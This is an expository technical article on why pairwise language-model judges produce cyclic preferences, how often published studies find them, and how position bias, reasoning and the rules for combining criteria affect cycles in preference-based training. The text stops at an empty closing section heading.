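# Cyclic preferences in pairwise AI judges, and what a policy trained on them converges to

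## What is a preference cycle, and why can no single score represent one?

Large language models first learn to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then adjust them so that their answers come closer to what people want. Much of the data for this adjustment comes from comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same question. These comparisons can form a preference cycle, or intransitivity, in which answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cycles cause trouble because the usual training method reduces all the comparisons to one number per answer.

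### The judge, the reward and the policy

The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y, and training changes that distribution. A pairwise judge is a model that takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and returns the probability P(y≻y') that y is better. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret this number as the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer y to y'. They suggest starting with an ordinary language model that is shown both responses and asked which is better, then training it further on human comparisons.

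The probability usually comes from the judge's output tokens. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) gave each of the two responses an identifying token, took the judge's log-probabilities for the two tokens and normalised them into a win rate. Language-model judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging also guarantees that P(y≻y') + P(y'≻y) = 1, the one constraint assumed throughout this subject. Any table of pairwise probabilities that meets this constraint is a general preference, whether or not scores could produce it.

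The usual pipeline does assume a score. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, set it out in two steps. The developers start with a dataset of triples: a prompt, the response that a human or AI annotator chose, and the response that lost. They then assume that each response has a hidden scalar reward r and that the Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices:

P(y≻y') = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))] = σ(r(y) − r(y'))

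Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of one unit gives about 0.73. The reward model is fitted by finding the r that makes the annotators' recorded choices most likely, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

In the second step, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise

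E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model before this step, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Rosset and colleagues describe the term as a way to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The fitted r is only an estimate, and optimising it without a penalty will move the policy toward responses that r scores too highly.

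One common version of the second step is group-relative reinforcement learning, or GRPO. The trainer samples K responses to the same prompt, scores them, and rewards each with its score minus the group mean. Because each prompt already has K responses, a pairwise judge can score them by comparing them with one another, without a fitted r.

### Why a cycle admits no score

A judge comparing three responses to one prompt might return P(A≻B) = 0.9, P(B≻C) = 0.6 and P(C≻A) = 0.6. The other probabilities follow from the constraint P(X≻Y) + P(Y≻X) = 1. Each cell below gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

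| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

One response beats another when its entry exceeds one half, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose some reward r agrees with the judge at least on who wins each pair. Then r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C), and r(C) > r(A). Chaining these gives r(A) > r(A), which is impossible, so no such r exists.

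The proof doesn't depend on the logistic function, and it would still hold if the 0.9 were 0.51. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, likewise require only that the winner of each pair get the higher reward. They show that if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the table contains no cycle. This is because a table without ties or cycles can always be sorted so that each response beats everything below it, and position in the sorted list can serve as the reward. A model that outputs one number per response therefore cannot represent a cyclic table, even with a bigger network, more data or a different curve in place of the logistic. To represent the cycle, a model has to take both responses as input at once.

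To find out whether there are cycles, it is enough to check groups of three responses, because Liu and colleagues also prove that any cycle, however long, implies a cycle of three. The argument is short when there are no ties. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and so on around a cycle of four or more responses back to y1. If y3 beats y1, then y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle of three. If y1 beats y3, dropping y2 leaves a cycle with one fewer response, and repeating the argument eventually gives a cycle of three.

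The table above also lacks a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response. A loses to C, B loses to A, and C loses to B, so "train the policy to produce the best response" has no obvious meaning. One possible training target is the Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time.

A set of responses can contain a cycle and still have a winner, meaning a response that beats every other. Liu and colleagues give a table of four responses in which the first beats the second with probability 0.51, the second beats the third with 0.51, and the third beats the first with 0.54. The fourth beats the first, second and third with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No reward can rank every pair in the table correctly, but a reward can still put the fourth response on top. If only the policy's final response matters, the cycle among the other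 three does no harm. With exactly three responses and no ties, a cycle includes all three, so each loses once and there is no winner.

### Ordered preferences that still do not fit

Bradley–Terry requires more than a consistent ranking. It sets the log-odds of a win, ln[P/(1−P)], equal to the difference in rewards. These differences add along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The odds of A over C must then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. A judge that returns 0.55 for A over C still ranks A above B and B above C, but no rewards can reproduce all three probabilities.

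| P(A≻B) | P(B≻C) | P(A≻C) | P(A≻C) that Bradley–Terry requires | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.69 | A, B, C |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.69 | A, B, C |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.93 | none: the preferences cycle |

In the middle row, the order survives and only the margins are off, but a fitted score can get the order wrong too. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, studied the Elo rating from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. In their example, one player narrowly beats two others, and the second player beats the third easily. For instance, suppose player 1 beats each opponent with probability 0.55, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability 0.9. When every pair meets equally often, the best-fitting ratings rank players by their total expected wins. Player 1 has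 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 and player 2 has 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35, so player 2 gets the higher rating, although player 1 is favored against both opponents. Any scores that put player 1 first, player 2 second and player 3 third would rank them correctly, but fitting Bradley–Terry does not produce such scores.

Work on language-model judges has separate words for the two kinds of failure. Xu and colleagues call a violation hard when the three comparisons close into a circle, and they report the share of instructions on which this happens. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge it was about 4 to 8%, and with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo 21 to 23%. The hard count is blunt. If A always beats B and B always beats C, then it treats P(A≻C) = 0 and P(A≻C) = 0.49 alike, although the judge in the second case is within a hair of being consistent. So they add a soft measure: from two of the three win rates, compute what Bradley–Terry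 requires of the other one, and average the distance between the observed and the required values over all three pairs. (The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.)

Their real example of a soft violation is small. GPT-4-Turbo's responses won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Bradley–Terry therefore requires GPT-4-Turbo to win 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but the judge preferred it 72% of the time. Calling this "non-transitive" is a bit misleading, because the order is intact and, if anything, the stronger model won more often than it should have. The judge violated additivity, the property named in Bertrand and colleagues' title. Writers use "intransitive" for both soft violations and hard cycles, and the difference matters because only hard cycles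 make a score impossible in principle.

### Cycles in probabilities and cycles in single verdicts

Weak stochastic transitivity, a condition from psychology, is the standard way to rule out hard cycles. It requires that whenever P(x≻y) ≥ ½ and P(y≻z) ≥ ½, also P(x≻z) ≥ ½. The condition uses probabilities because single verdicts are noisy. A judge that flips a fair coin for each of the three pairs has no preferences, but its verdicts form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, one in each direction.

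If the judge in the running example gave one independent random verdict per pair, it would produce the circle A over B over C over A with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, and the opposite circle with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. The total, 34%, is not much more than a judge flipping coins would produce. The direction of the circles is far more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions are always equally likely; for the judge with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.69, each has probability 0.11. In the running example, one direction is about twenty times as likely as the other. Taking the probability directly from the judge's tokens, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids most of the difficulty of circles that arise by chance from random verdicts.

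May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from observed circular choices that utility theory, which assigns each option a number, could not reflect people's actual preferences in many economic situations. In the experiment, 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time, and 17 of them (27%) chose in a circle. Coin flips would produce about as many circles but would split them between the two directions, whereas all 17 ran the same way.

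Even so, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, listed May's study among those that had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky designed a set of gambles to produce one. They ran from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. The steps were small enough that people might ignore the change in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, yet notice the change between the two ends. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, 8 showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session and came back for five weekly sessions, in which they chose between each pair 20 times. Six of the eight violated the condition, five of them significantly. The experiment shows that some people can be led into stable cycles, but it was not designed to measure how common cycles are.

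Even that modest conclusion is disputed. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and found violations of their own test no more often than chance would produce. They object to weak stochastic transitivity itself. They describe a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom. Over many weeks, the professor chooses place A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These probabilities form a cycle, even though the professor has a consistent ranking on each day.

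Such a mixture of rankings can cycle only up to a limit. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. This is the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues test for. The professor's choices add up to exactly 2. The running example gives 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1, so no crowd of individually consistent people, and no single person who switches between rankings, could have produced these probabilities. If each verdict comes from a momentary set of choices across all three pairs, that set must be cyclic at least a tenth of the time.

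## How often do LLM judges produce cycles?

Published rates of cyclic preference in language-model judges range from under 1% to more than 20%. Much of that spread arises because some researchers count triples while others count prompts, and because they treat ties differently. Each rate should also be compared with the rate a judge would produce by chance.

### What chance produces

If a judge decides each comparison by coin flip, 25% of triples are cyclic on average, but larger groups are much more likely to contain a cycle. Four responses need six verdicts, which can come out in 64 ways. Only 24 of these, one for each possible ranking, contain no cycle, so 62.5% of groups of four contain at least one. Eight responses form 56 triples, of which 14 are cyclic on average, and only about one group of eight in 6,700 has no cycle.

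Kendall and Smith published a quick way to count cyclic triples in 1940, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply it to language models. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. A response with s wins is therefore on top in s(s−1)/2 triples, one for each pair of responses it beat. Adding these up over the group gives the number of triples without a cycle, and the rest are cyclic:

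cyclic triples = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s(s−1)/2

In the four-response table from Liu and colleagues, the fourth response beats the other three, which form a cycle. The responses have 1, 1, 1 and 3 wins, so the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 cyclic triple.

The number of cyclic triples also has a maximum, n(n²−4)/24 for an even number of responses n. With eight responses, at most 20 of the 56 triples (36%) can be cyclic. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, ζ, is one minus the ratio of the actual count to this maximum. It is 1 for a judge with no cycles and 0 for a judge with the maximum number of cyclic triples. A judge that decides each comparison by coin flip averages 0.30 with eight responses.

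| Responses in the group | Triples | Cyclic triples from coin flips (average) | Coin-flipped groups with a cycle | Most cyclic triples possible | Cyclic triples at a 5% rate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 56 | 14 | over 99.9% | 20 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 560 | 140 | over 99.9% | 168 | 28 |

A 5% rate sounds low, but in a group of eight it means nearly three cyclic triples.

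A judge whose probabilities fit Bradley–Terry perfectly will sometimes produce cycles if each verdict is one random draw from those probabilities. With three responses equally spaced in reward, a judge that prefers each response to the next-best one with probability 0.6 produces a cycle 22% of the time. The rate falls to 11% at 0.75 and 2% at 0.9. So if a judge gives one random verdict per pair, a cycle rate of 5 or 10% doesn't show that its underlying probabilities cycle.

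### Cycles on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions for comparing models' answers. For each instruction, the judge compared each pair of answers from three models twice in each order. Their hard count is the percentage of non-transitive cases (PNT), and their soft measure is the soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD).

The PNT depends heavily on ties. Xu and colleagues counted any win rate between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible patterns, and 13 of those fit a ranking that allows ties. Of the other 14, only two are hard cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. The other 12 include at least one tie, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie. The PNT figures of 4 to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo include all 14 patterns,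 so they are not rates of hard cycles. A judge that picked win, loss or tie at random with equal probability would have a PNT of 52%, so 25% is the wrong chance baseline for these figures.

Xu and colleagues also counted without the tie band, which leaves almost only closed cycles. The first column below gives the three models' win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which show how close the models are in quality.

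| Models' win rates | GPT-4-Turbo, all 14 patterns | GPT-4-Turbo, closed circles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all 14 patterns | GPT-3.5-Turbo, closed circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 27%, 15% | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| 51%, 27%, 26% | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| 30%, 27%, 15% | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| 27%, 26%, 22% | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The highest rate of cycles was 2.86%, or 23 of 805 instructions. A triple like the running example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 around the cycle, is therefore an exception in this data.

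The SNTD, which needs no tie band, was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Because it also reflects soft violations, it doesn't measure how often preferences actually cycle.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged win rates over all 805 instructions. They found no hard cycle in any of the 1,140 triples formed by their 20 models. One did appear when they used a single call per pair with the answers in random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. A leaderboard needs only these averages, but training rewards responses one prompt at a time, so the rates for single instructions matter more for training.

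Both judges date from 2023, and their rates are best read as history.

### Cycles in long answers, summaries and triage

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (*LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026) tested three newer judges on questions that need long answers. Most of the answers in their test sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Each judge compared each pair three times at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, and the majority verdict counted. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

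These percentages overstate the share of all triples that cycle, because the researchers excluded triples they call "not testable". For example, if B beats both A and C, the triple is excluded because comparing A with C can't form a cycle. This rule never excludes a cyclic triple, so it raises the rate. The size of the increase depends on whether triples in which B loses twice are also excluded, which the researchers' example leaves unclear. A coin-flipping judge would score 33% on this measure if only double wins are excluded, and 50% if double losses are too. If the labels A, B and C are unrelated to quality, the published rates convert roughly to shares of all triples as follows.

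| Judge | Published rate | Implied share of all triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 4.4–8.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | 5.7–10.7% |

The gap between the judges remains after the conversion. It has little to do with accuracy, since all three agreed with the human preference 68 to 69% of the time.

For summaries, the best evidence comes from Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. They took 30 articles from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, and used summaries of each article from eight systems. Four judges compared every pair three times and had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not declare a tie. Each prompt asked about one criterion, such as coherence, rather than overall quality. These are the results for coherence:

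| Judge | Cyclic triples | Articles with at least one cycle | Most cyclic triples in one article (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33% | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 47% | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50% | 8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50% | 17 |

The same verdicts therefore give a cycle rate of 4% if we count triples and 50% if we count articles. Neither figure is misleading if the unit is clear. The share of articles shows how often a judge's verdicts on eight summaries fail to form a ranking, and the share of triples shows how far the verdicts are from forming one.

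Even the share of cyclic triples depends on which verdicts are wrong, not just how many. If a judge ranks eight summaries perfectly except for one reversed verdict between neighbours, there is no cycle, because the verdicts fit a ranking with those two swapped. If the one reversed verdict is between the top and bottom summaries, each of the six summaries in between forms a cyclic triple with them.

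On its worst article, Mistral-Small-3.1 produced 17 cyclic triples. Coin flips would average 14, so its verdicts there were no more orderly than random ones. Across all 30 articles, however, an average of only 4.1% of its triples were cyclic.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are sparse noise, partly because forcing each judge's verdicts into the nearest consistent ranking did not reliably bring them closer to human rankings. This is weak evidence, because breaking a stable circular preference at an arbitrary point might not help either. A better test would be to rerun the judge and check whether the same triples cycle in the same direction.

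Pokharel and colleagues tested judges on decisions about people instead of text quality. The judges decided which of two homeless households should get housing first, using records from St. Louis, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. They were three small models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Llama produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets, and Qwen the most on three of them. Yet Qwen's final rankings were the most stable from one run to the next. A judge that produces many cycles can still give stable rankings because it can repeat the same circular verdicts in every run, and a ranking method will then turn them into the same list.

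They also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about constant as they included more households or patients. In a Bradley–Terry model with n items equally spaced on a scale, that share falls roughly as 1/n², because most pairs in a long list are far apart and easy to judge. They take this difference as evidence that the judges' errors do not follow that model.

The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from each dataset. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole dataset, so the expected share of cyclic triples stays constant for any judge. The share falls in the Bradley–Terry model only because each added item extends the scale. A Bradley–Terry judge would also show a constant share on random subsets of a fixed population.

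Responses sampled from one policy for one prompt are random draws from a fixed population, so the expected share of cyclic triples stays the same however many responses the trainer samples. The total number of triples grows roughly with the cube of the number of responses.

### Near-ties and weak judges

Cycles are most common when the responses are close in quality. Xu and colleagues checked every triple of their 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and both of their measures peaked where the gaps between the models were smallest. The pattern was similar for summaries, where Llama-3.1-70B produced at least one cycle on 67% of articles when it judged fluency, against 33% for coherence. Gupta and Kumar point out that almost all the summaries in SummEval are fluent, so the judge has little basis for choosing between them.

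The Bradley–Terry calculation above would predict this for noisy verdicts, since the chance of a cycle rises from 2% to 22% as neighbouring responses get closer. One would also expect it if the judge weighs several qualities and shifts between them when no response is clearly better. Xu and colleagues favour this second explanation for part of their data, because GPT-4-Turbo produced a few cycles even on instructions where the order of the answers never changed the winner. But these cycles were rare. In the closest group of models, only one of the 217 such instructions was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588.

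Weaker judges generally produce more cycles, and Pokharel and colleagues draw the same conclusion from earlier measurements by other groups. But the number of cycles is a poor test of a judge's quality. On AlpacaEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a lower cycle rate than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four groups of models, and Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases explain this. A judge that can't tell which answer is better but always prefers the longer one will rank the answers by length and never produce a cycle.

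Mistral-Small-3.1 is another example. Its ranking of the summarisation systems for coherence had almost no correlation with the human ranking (0.07, where 1 means identical), while the other judges scored 0.57 to 0.71. Yet about 96% of its triples were free of cycles. A low cycle rate means that a score could reproduce most of the judge's verdicts, but that score may still be a poor measure of quality.

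### Position bias

A judge's bias toward one position in the prompt can create cycles or hide them, depending on how the researchers order the answers. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer produces a cycle on every triple if the three prompts show A then B, B then C, and C then A. If A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C, the same judge produces no cycles and looks perfectly consistent. If the order is random for each pair, its choices are effectively coin flips, and 25% of triples are cyclic.

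Position bias makes some of the published rates harder to interpret. Jahan and colleagues list the three comparisons in the rotating order, A–B, B–C, C–A. If their prompts followed it, a preference for the first answer would have raised their cycle rates. Swapping the answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout and hardly changed it for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest cycles. Gupta and Kumar made three calls per pair, so they could not have balanced the two orders exactly. If the same system's summary usually came first, position bias would have made their judges look more consistent than they were.

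Xu and colleagues found that averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both answer orders produced 17 to 44% fewer non-transitive cases than using a random order. The reduction was smallest for the most closely matched group of models, where the judge had the least evidence for a preference once the order bias was removed.

Averaging GPT-3.5-Turbo's probabilities over both answer orders slightly increased its number of non-transitive cases. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its verdicts. If a judge gives the first answer a probability near 1 in both orders, the average is near 0.5, which Xu and colleagues counted as a tie. So most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21 to 23% non-transitive rate comes from ties caused by position bias. When they removed the tie band, the rate fell to 2% or less.

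Accuracy also depends on whether the results from the two answer orders are combined before or after choosing a verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and let it choose either answer or a tie. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy, while averaging the probabilities first and then taking the verdict gave 73.1%. Two opposite verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities behind them still show which preference was stronger.

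### Reasoning before the verdict

When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before judging their closest group of models, its judgments depended less on the order of the answers but were more often non-transitive. The number of instructions on which order made no difference rose from 217 to 301, while the number with non-transitive preferences rose from 68 to 153 and the number of closed circles rose from 23 to 47. They suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may not be transitive.

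Part of the increase may have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Reasoning also made severe position bias more common. If a judge is nearly certain of opposite verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, the average lands very close to 0.5. A tie band would count this as a tie, but without one, tiny differences decide the winner and the results are close to coin flips. This can produce more cycles even if the judge's criteria aren't circular.

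### Scoring answers one at a time

A judge can also score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 9, with the higher score winning. If each answer has one fixed score, cycles are impossible. The effect on accuracy depends on the judge. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was most accurate with direct comparison, at 90.5% against 88.0% for separate scores. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2% for direct comparison.

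Scoring answers separately rules out cycles only if each answer is reduced to a single number. One method that Wang and colleagues tested uses the judge's whole probability distribution over scores for each answer. It prefers the answer more likely to score higher when one score is drawn at random from each distribution, and this can produce cycles. Suppose the judge gives A a score of 2, 4 or 9, B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and C a score of 3, 5 or 7, each with probability one third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 5 of the 9 possible combinations. All three answers have an average score of 5, so comparing averages gives a three-way tie.

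### What to expect in a training group

In group-relative reinforcement learning, all the responses come from one policy. In the measurements above, Xu and colleagues compared answers from different models, Gupta and Kumar compared summaries from different systems, and Jahan and colleagues compared mostly answers from different people. Responses from one policy are likely to be closer in quality than any of these, and responses of similar quality produce more cycles. A trainer who asks for only one verdict per pair, in one order, to save money would also lose the benefit of averaging.

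The 2.86% rate of cyclic triples for the closest group of models on AlpacaEval is probably the best low estimate. At that rate, a group of eight responses would contain 1.6 cyclic triples on average. At 10.7%, the upper end of the converted rate for Gemini-2.5-flash, it would contain 6. Both averages are extrapolations, and a strong judge could produce far fewer cycles on a prompt where the responses clearly differ.

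The cycle rate depends at least as much on the judge as on the responses. The newest judges in these studies, including Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout, came out in 2025, and models released since may have different rates. Newer judges don't always produce fewer cycles, since GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the judges that Jahan and colleagues tested, though it was the oldest. A trainer can measure the rate without human labels by having the judge compare every pair of responses within each of a sample of groups and applying the Kendall–Smith formula.

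## How do several criteria or several judges produce cycles?

A judge can produce a cycle even when each of its criteria ranks the responses consistently. In that case, the cycle comes from the rule that combines the criteria. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for voters choosing between candidates, and it works the same way when criteria replace voters.

### Three consistent criteria, one cycle

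Suppose a judge ranks responses A, B and C on accuracy, clarity and brevity.

| Criterion | First (3 points) | Second (2 points) | Third (1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A judge that picks whichever response wins on more criteria therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two criteria to one.

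Adding the points instead gives a three-way tie. A gets 3 + 1 + 2, B gets 2 + 3 + 1, and C gets 1 + 2 + 3, so each totals 6. Other points might produce a ranking, but totals can never produce a cycle, because each response has a single total.

Adding up points across criteria prevents cycles only if a response gets the same points whatever it is compared with. Suppose a judge compares two responses on three criteria, giving 2 points to the better one and 1 to the other on each. If A is better than B on two criteria, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two, then each wins its comparison by 5 to 4 and the preferences form a cycle. The same can happen when a judge reads two responses together and marks each out of ten, because an average answer may get a higher mark beside a poor answer than beside an excellent one.

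### Which combination rules can cycle

Fixed weights don't prevent cycles if the judge counts wins. As long as each of the three criteria has less than half the total weight, any two of them outweigh the third, and the cycle remains. If one criterion has more than half, the judge copies its ranking. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalizes this to any rule that uses only the criteria's rankings, decides each pair without regard to other responses, and respects unanimous agreement. With three or more responses, such a rule either fails to produce a ranking in some cases or always follows a single criterion. Adding up the criteria's points avoids this dilemma because points also record how far apart the responses are.

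Averaging win probabilities can also produce a cycle. Suppose each criterion follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the points above as its rewards. A leads B by one point on accuracy and on brevity and trails by two points on clarity, so its win probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.12. The average is 0.53, so A beats B. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A. The logistic function flattens as the gap grows, so a two-point loss lowers the average less than two one-point wins raise it. Averaging the log-odds would avoid this, because under Bradley–Terry the log-odds are differences in reward. Here they add up to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, a tie, as when adding the points.

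A judge may also change its weights from pair to pair. Suppose it decides each comparison on the criterion where the two responses differ most. Then B beats A on clarity, C beats B on brevity, and A beats C on accuracy. The same points now produce a cycle in the opposite direction.

| Rule | Result for the three criteria above | Can it cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Add fixed points, with or without fixed weights | Three-way tie if the weights are equal | No |
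| Count criteria won | A over B over C over A, 2 to 1 each time | Yes, unless one criterion has at least half the weight |
| Average the win probabilities | A over B over C over A, 0.53 each time | Yes |
| Average the log-odds | Three-way tie | Not if every criterion fits Bradley–Terry |
| Decide on the largest gap | A over C over B over A | Yes |

Tversky's gambles relied on people overlooking small differences but noticing large ones. This is another case where the weights change with the pair. Suppose a judge prefers the more accurate response unless the two are within one point of each other on accuracy, in which case it prefers the clearer one.

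| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 13 |

A and B are one point apart on accuracy, so the judge decides on clarity and prefers A. It prefers B to C for the same reason. A and C are two points apart on accuracy, so the judge decides on accuracy and prefers C. Two criteria are enough to produce this cycle. Adding the two scores would rank the responses A, B, C. A judge that always went by accuracy, however small the difference, would rank them C, B, A.

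These rules differ in how strong a cycle they can produce. If a judge averages consistent criteria, its probabilities around a cycle of three can't add up to more than 2, the same limit as for a mixture of rankings. A judge that applies the accuracy rule above without error prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 1 each, for a total of 3. Counting wins and then declaring the winner with certainty also gives 3. A total above 2, such as the 2.1 in the running example, therefore means that some criterion is itself circular or that the judge does more than average its criteria.

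### Do weighted checklists cause cycles?

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces cyclic preferences to inconsistent ranking on a single criterion and to the reduction of several criteria to one metric. It applies the second point to an earlier training method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). In RLCF, a language-model judge scores a response on each item of a checklist, a second model supplies weights for the items, and the weighted sum is the response's reward. According to the paper, combining the scores with these weights "can lead to intransitivity".

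The RLCF paper notes that its judge evaluates each response on its own. Each response therefore gets one reward, and these rewards can't produce a cycle. Bad weights may produce a bad ranking, but not a cyclic one. A cycle would require something extra, such as a judge that rescored the responses for every comparison, or weights that depended on which two responses were being compared.

The claim does hold for the combination that Zhang and colleagues study in the rest of their paper. Their judge compares two responses on each item, and their method takes a weighted average of the resulting win probabilities. The 0.53 example shows that such an average can produce a cycle even if every item is consistent. They also cite Tversky in support of the claim, but he describes the opposite mechanism. The people in his experiment chose in circles because they did not reduce each gamble to one number.

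Adding scores always produces an order, but that order depends on the scale chosen for each criterion. If first place on accuracy earned 10 points instead of 3, A would total 13 and the other two 6 each.

### One joint verdict or one verdict per item

When a judge weighs a whole checklist in a single verdict, the importance it gives each item can change from pair to pair. Zhang and colleagues tested whether splitting the checklist reduces cycles. They used 100 held-out prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset built from real conversations between users and AI models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had written a checklist for each prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated several responses to each prompt, and Qwen3-14B compared them in pairs.

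In the joint check, the judge saw the full checklist and gave one score for how much it preferred one response to the other. In the single check, it compared the two responses on one item at a time. The researchers counted how often the preferences contained a cycle of any length and how often there was no Condorcet winner. For the single check, they calculated both measures for each item and averaged them over items and prompts.

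Both judges often produced cycles when the groups were large, partly because larger groups contain many more triples. Splitting the checklist made cycles and cases without a Condorcet winner less common, but eliminated neither. All the responses to a prompt came from one model, so the setup is closer to a training group than the earlier comparisons between different models or systems.

The joint judge may have shifted its weights between pairs, which would explain the improvement because a judge that sees one item has nothing to weigh. One narrow question may also be easier to answer consistently. The single-check figures describe cycles within items, but a trainer who needs one reward still has to combine the items. If the trainer counts items won or averages the win probabilities, Condorcet's paradox can bring back cycles that no single item contains. The experiment therefore doesn't establish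 that the combined preference has fewer cycles. The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner, the training target that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps the items separate instead of combining them.

### Panels of judges and populations of annotators

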